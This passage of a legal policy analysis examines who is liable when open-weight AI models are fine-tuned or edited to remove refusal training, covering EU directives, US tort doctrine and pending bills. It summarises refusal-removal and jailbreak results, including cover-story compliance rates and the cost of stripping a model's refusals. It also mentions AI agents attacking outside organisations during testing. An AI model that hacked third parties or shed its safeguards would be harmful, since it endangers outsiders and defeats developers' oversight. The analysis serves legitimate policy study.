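A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and not every country has its legislation ready. In Germany, new rules covering apps, other software and AI apply from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that public consultation on Austria's draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Until Austria passes one, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the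 directive directly against a private company, though Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

For harms outside the directive, victims depend on national fault rules. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to require reasonable safeguards from everyone in the chain, in proportion to their control over the model. They cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act once it knew its autocomplete suggestions were defaming someone. By the same reasoning, a modifier who hosts a model and ignores reports of harmful answers could be liable. A modifier who tested the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning would have evidence of reasonable care, which matters much more here than in a no-fault claim.

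Fault is hard for a claimant to prove when the evidence is on someone else's computers. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume a causal link. It later withdrew the proposal, a decision that Hacker and Holweg call potentially hasty.

Attacks by AI agents on outside organisations during testing revived the debate in 2026. Uuk told Jahangir that members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

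*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October, the centrist groups that support the Commission's president were divided over whether to bring back liability rules. A Green member argued for the rules by comparing AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovative.

Virkkunen's position is more convincing on prevention than on compensation. A fine under the AI Act does not compensate victims, and the one-third rule exempts most modifiers from the act's duties for model providers. New rules on evidence could help a business attacked with a modified model, but only if it could identify who had modified or supplied the model.

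## How would US law divide responsibility for a modified model?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Someone harmed through the use of a modified model would usually have to sue under tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury. Tort law differs between states and comes largely from court decisions, most of them about physical goods such as machines and drugs. Newer statutes on advanced AI add duties for the largest developers but barely apply to people who modify a model.

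### Is a model a product?

If a model counts as a product, a victim can argue that its design was defective, and in many states doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as tangible goods but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether product liability law covers software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about ideas its chatbots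 expressed. Refusal training is easier to describe as design than as an idea, so this distinction would help a victim who argued that a model lacked proper safeguards.

The judge also let the mother argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because it had allegedly supplied model technology and helped build it into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the ruling. Neither case involved weights that an outsider had changed.

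Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute goods. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers could be subject to it, while a hobbyist who uploads a modified model would more likely face a negligence claim.

### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. In a slightly more precise form, it is careless to omit a precaution when

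$$B<(p_0-p_1)\,L$$

B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without it and with it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the firm that fine-tuned a model on its support emails could have tested the model's refusals before and after for $3,000, and that testing would have cut the chance of a $5 million injury from 0.2% to 0.05%. The test would have prevented $7,500 of harm on average, more than it cost, so skipping it was careless. Juries rarely do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors.

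Only risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time matter, so published research can change the outcome of a case. Before 2023, the firm could have said that it had no reason to expect fine-tuning on harmless emails to weaken refusal. That excuse has been much weaker since Qi and colleagues published their experiments.

The same research makes it hard for the upstream developer to argue that it couldn't foresee someone removing a model's refusals, especially since Hugging Face hosts thousands of models tagged as having had them removed. But foreseeability alone doesn't make the release negligent. The victim must also identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If that precaution is withholding the weights, the burden (B in the Hand formula) includes everything that lawful users would lose.

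### Is there a better design?

In many states, a victim who alleges a defective design must prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would apply a similar test to AI developers nationally. According to the copy on congress.wiki, the victim would have to show that another design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

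Better refusal training is a poor alternative if a modifier can remove it just as easily, and tamper-resistant training has proved easy to defeat. Filtering the pretraining data is better supported by evidence, at least for biological weapons. A cyberattack victim would have a weaker argument, because filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability. The strength of a design claim about a modified model may therefore depend more on the kind of harm than on how well the original model refused harmful requests.

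A victim could also argue that the developer should have kept the model closed. A court might answer that a closed service is a different product, because customers can't run it privately or adapt it freely. The AI LEAD Act makes an exception to its usual test when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", but that exception seems unlikely to cover a general-purpose model with many ordinary uses.

When nobody has changed the weights, the choice of training method matters more. If a jailbreak got past a model trained with ordinary SFT, the victim could cite the lower attack success rates that Nguyen and colleagues found with ORPO. The developer could reply that ORPO is a less reasonable alternative because the ORPO models refused about a third of the safe prompts.

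### When someone removes a safety feature

Cases about modified machines are a close comparison for the deliberate removal of refusal. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when a third party's substantial modification makes a safe product dangerous, even if the modification was foreseeable. Under that rule, evidence that people remove refusal would do little to help a victim's design claim against the upstream developer.

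One exception could matter for open weights. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, because the manufacturer might have deliberately made it usable without the guard. A victim could make the same argument about weights that a developer publishes so others can change them. The developer would answer that it invited people to adapt the model, not to remove its refusals. A licence like Llama 4's, which forbids intentional removal, would support that answer, but an MIT licence would not.

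Many other states give foreseeability more weight than *Robinson* did. An upstream developer in those states will find it harder to argue that an alteration was unforeseeable as researchers and hobbyists remove refusal behaviour more often.

Even in New York, a manufacturer may have to warn people about a modification it can foresee. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using the grinder without the guard, even though the design claim would fail under *Robinson*.

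For open weights, a useful warning would be that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal and that modifiers should test for this. The vague statements about harmful content that Chae and colleagues found on many model cards may not be enough. A useful warning would protect the upstream developer against claims over accidental loss of refusal and make it harder for the modifier to claim ignorance of the risk. It would do nothing about deliberate removal, because the modifier already knows what the change does and the eventual victim never sees the model card.

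### The original model as a component

A base model inside someone else's chatbot resembles a component, such as an engine in another company's boat. Under the component-parts doctrine, the supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, whoever assembled the product is responsible.

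An upstream developer that publishes weights and never hears from the modifier has a good defence under this doctrine, provided the model was reasonably safe when released. The defence is weaker for a company that fine-tunes a closed model on a customer's data and runs the result, because the company takes part in the modification, can test the customer's version, and can refuse to run it.

The victim could still argue that the original was defective because its refusals were so fragile. But they would again need to identify a better design, since a component is not defective merely because someone can misuse or damage it.

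### Criminal misuse and proof of cause

A person who uses a modified model to attack someone is responsible for the attack. Whether anyone else is also responsible depends partly on whether the attack was foreseeable. Under the general American rule, another person's crime does not excuse careless conduct if the conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. Evidence that criminals can cheaply remove a model's refusals would help a victim meet this test.

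Courts can still reject such claims because the defendant had no control over the criminal. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained guns. An upstream developer could make the same argument about strangers who downloaded its weights. The analogy is imperfect because a developer decides what the model learns and whether to release it, and can study likely misuse beforehand.

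The victim must also show that the modification probably made a difference. Using h(θ, x) as before for the chance that a model with weights θ answers request x harmfully, the share of the modified model's harmful answers for which the modification accounts is

$$1-\frac{h(\theta,x)}{h(\theta',x)}$$

The victim of a civil wrong usually has to prove that each point is more likely than not to be true, so a share would help the victim's case only if it were above one half. Courts have used similar arithmetic to decide whether a chemical caused a disease.

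It is harder to prove that removing a model's refusals caused a harm when the original model was easy to jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests, the original GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time when given a cover story, and the version edited to remove its refusals complied every time. The edit therefore accounts for 36% of the edited model's compliance, so an attacker who would otherwise have used the cover story probably didn't need the edit. On plain harmful requests, the original complied less than 10% of the time and the edited model at least 88%, so the edit accounts for about 89% or more of the edited model's compliance.

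Repeated attempts would weaken the case further, because three independent attempts on the original model, each with a 64% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The upstream developer could similarly argue that the attacker could have downloaded another company's model instead.

A business's negligence claim might fail for a different reason if the business lost only money. Many courts restrict such claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude much of the damage from fraud and cyberattacks.

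### Who ends up paying

A jury can divide fault among several defendants, but states differ on how much each must pay. Suppose a victim suffers $1 million in damage, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to an anonymous modifier, 20% to the company that ran the chatbot and 10% to the upstream developer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim can collect $300,000 from the other two. If the victim can collect the whole amount from any defendant, the developer could owe $1 million. Victims therefore have a reason to sue the upstream developer even when the modifier is mostly to blame.

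This question is becoming more urgent because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays.

Contracts can shift the cost of liability from one party to another. Llama 4's licence, for example, requires users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use. A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote for state legislatures would void contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

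### SB 1047 and the ten-million-dollar line

California's legislature tried to divide responsibility for modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

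Below that line, much of the responsibility would have stayed with the original developer, which had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The rule would have pushed developers to consider, before releasing any weights, that others might remove the model's refusals. It would also have exposed developers to claims over changes they could neither see nor stop, although it did not require them to guarantee that no harm would occur.

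The bill's $10 million threshold for modifiers was badly suited to the removal of refusal, which cost about $4,400 for GLM-5.3. Newsom objected more generally that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, and the evidence on modification supports him. But the bill's drafters may have wanted a threshold that small firms and researchers would never reach, and it would have served that purpose well.

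### The state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California's law has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

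All three laws set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's law, SB 53, counts fine-tuning as well as the original training towards that total, but a person is a frontier developer only if they themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The edit to GLM-5.3 took roughly one twelve-thousandth of the threshold amount. Even the original developer of an open-weight model can fall below the threshold. Meta would have done so with the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

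Frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. This duty covers the developer's own changes. If a third party downloads the weights and removes the model's refusals, the developer has not deployed anything new, and the third party is normally too small for the law to cover.

Covered companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that companies can comply with the California law by publishing documents that reveal almost nothing, and cites xAI's brief and general safety framework as an example. Illinois's law provides for outside audits, though the companies will choose and pay their auditors. The published documents could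 still help a victim in court if they showed that a developer had foreseen the removal of its safeguards and done nothing about it.

### The federal proposals

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft's definition of development, as quoted by Bullock, includes fine-tuning and other substantial changes to a model's weights before deployment. The draft might therefore have blocked a state law requiring anyone who modifies a model to test whether it refuses harmful requests before releasing it, but it would have left in place ordinary tort law and rules on how people use models.

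*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three bills now under discussion would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main control | Position on federal standards or liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Binding standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
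| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | A licensing regime |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The power to block a release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them. None of the controls in the table would much affect someone who edits a model at home. But if every modified version needed its own approval, regulators would have to review thousands of uploads, most of them harmless.

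*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), an earlier text, counts fine-tuning and modification as part of a company's spending on AI development. That could help identify very large developers, but it would not cover someone who spends a few thousand dollars modifying a model.

Critics claim that SAFE would make developers liable for later versions of their models that other people have fine-tuned. The bill's liability rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, leaves this open in two ways. It is unclear whether a heavily modified version still counts as the original developer's model. The harmful action must also be unintended, and a criminal who orders an attack from a model without refusals plainly intends it. The critics' claim is more plausible for accidental loss. If a firm fine-tuned an agent for a harmless purpose and this led it to hack an outsider without being told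 to, a broad reading of the rule could make the original developer liable.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but not fine-tuned versions. The sponsors published draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, so Congress could still address fine-tuned versions by defining when a modified version stops being the developer's model. Most provisions of the proposed legislation, SAFE, would take effect only after 18 months.

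Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators want both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. A modifier could count as a maker or a user, depending on how a bill defined those terms.

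### Duties on the upstream developer

The upstream developer decides what the model learns and whether to release its weights, and it usually has the most money and expertise. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that frontier developers need wider duties of care because a general-purpose model's capabilities can be dangerous whatever its intended use. This argument fits the evidence on refusal, since a modifier who removes refusal exposes an ability that the upstream developer had already trained into the model.

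The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on strict liability goes further, treating the development, training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. This would give developers a strong reason to assume that someone will remove their safeguards. But it could end the release of useful open-weight models that add little risk, because no amount of testing would remove the liability.

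Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, defines a "substantial alteration" as a modification by someone else that, among other things, materially changes a model's capabilities or behaviour. Removing a model's refusals changes its behaviour even if it adds no capability, so it could meet that part of the definition.

### Duties on the modifier

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Because fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and risks, Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" and would base liability on control over the change. The modifier would have a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, separate responsibilities for the training data, and duties to disclose risks and keep records. Zhang would judge foreseeability objectively, by which new capabilities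 a modifier ought to have expected.

The objective standard would cover a firm that accidentally weakened a model's refusals and never thought to check. The records would also help courts compare the model before and after the change, which a victim needs to prove causation. The proposal works less well against anonymous uploaders, who are unlikely to keep records that could be used to sue them. A modifier may also control the change without understanding it, especially if the upstream developer has published no test results to compare against.

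### Duties on the deployer

A deployer offers the finished system to users. It knows who they are and can filter their requests, insure against injuries the system might cause, and stop the service at once. American product law already partly supports holding deployers responsible, because a business that sells someone else's product as its own can be liable as though it were the manufacturer.

Holding the deployer liable would give victims a defendant they can find when a company sells access to an unrestricted model. It would not help when an attacker downloads the weights and runs the model privately, because the attacker is then also the deployer.

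### Liability by knowledge and control

Another approach would assign responsibility according to what each person knew and could control, whatever their place in the chain. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for helping a terrorist attack merely because they had provided a widely available service and failed to remove terrorists from it. The ruling concerned a federal terrorism statute, but the court relied on common-law rules about knowingly helping someone do wrong. By analogy, releasing a general-purpose model would not by itself make a developer an accomplice, but customising one for a known criminal could.

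Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This is a good reason not to expect developers to supervise people who modify the model, and an equally good reason to expect them to work carefully before release.

Negligence law considers what a person should have known as well as what they actually knew. Otherwise, a developer that tested how dangerous its model could become would be worse off than one that never tested. After several years of published experiments, developers should know how easily a model can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

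### Combining the duties

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options for governments: regulate modifiers directly, make upstream developers reduce the risk from modifications, or clarify tort law and issue voluntary guidance. The paper covers the EU and the UK, but Congress and the states have the same choices.

Direct regulation applies to the people who make the changes, but they are numerous and range from hobbyists to large companies, so one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all. Rules for upstream developers are easier to enforce, but developers cannot predict every modification and might respond by restricting harmless ones. Guidance and clearer tort law would burden innovation least, though they may be too weak to prevent serious harm.

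Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and some duties for upstream developers, with targeted rules for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Among other things, they suggest that upstream developers limit what modifications people can make. A company that fine-tunes closed models for its customers can do this, but current methods cannot enforce such limits on published weights. For those, the upstream duties would have to consist mainly of work before release, such as filtering data and testing how dangerous a modified version could become.

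Duties on American developers also leave out much of the market. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) observes that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, and proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would shield developers from some liability. The best argument for a safe harbour is that heavy liability could stop American releases and leave users with foreign models whose developers are much harder to sue. But an unconditional shield would remove a reason for developers to take care before release, the only time they control the model. Congress could instead protect only developers that had tested the worst case, filtered out dangerous knowledge where practical, and published refusal results that modifiers could use as a baseline.
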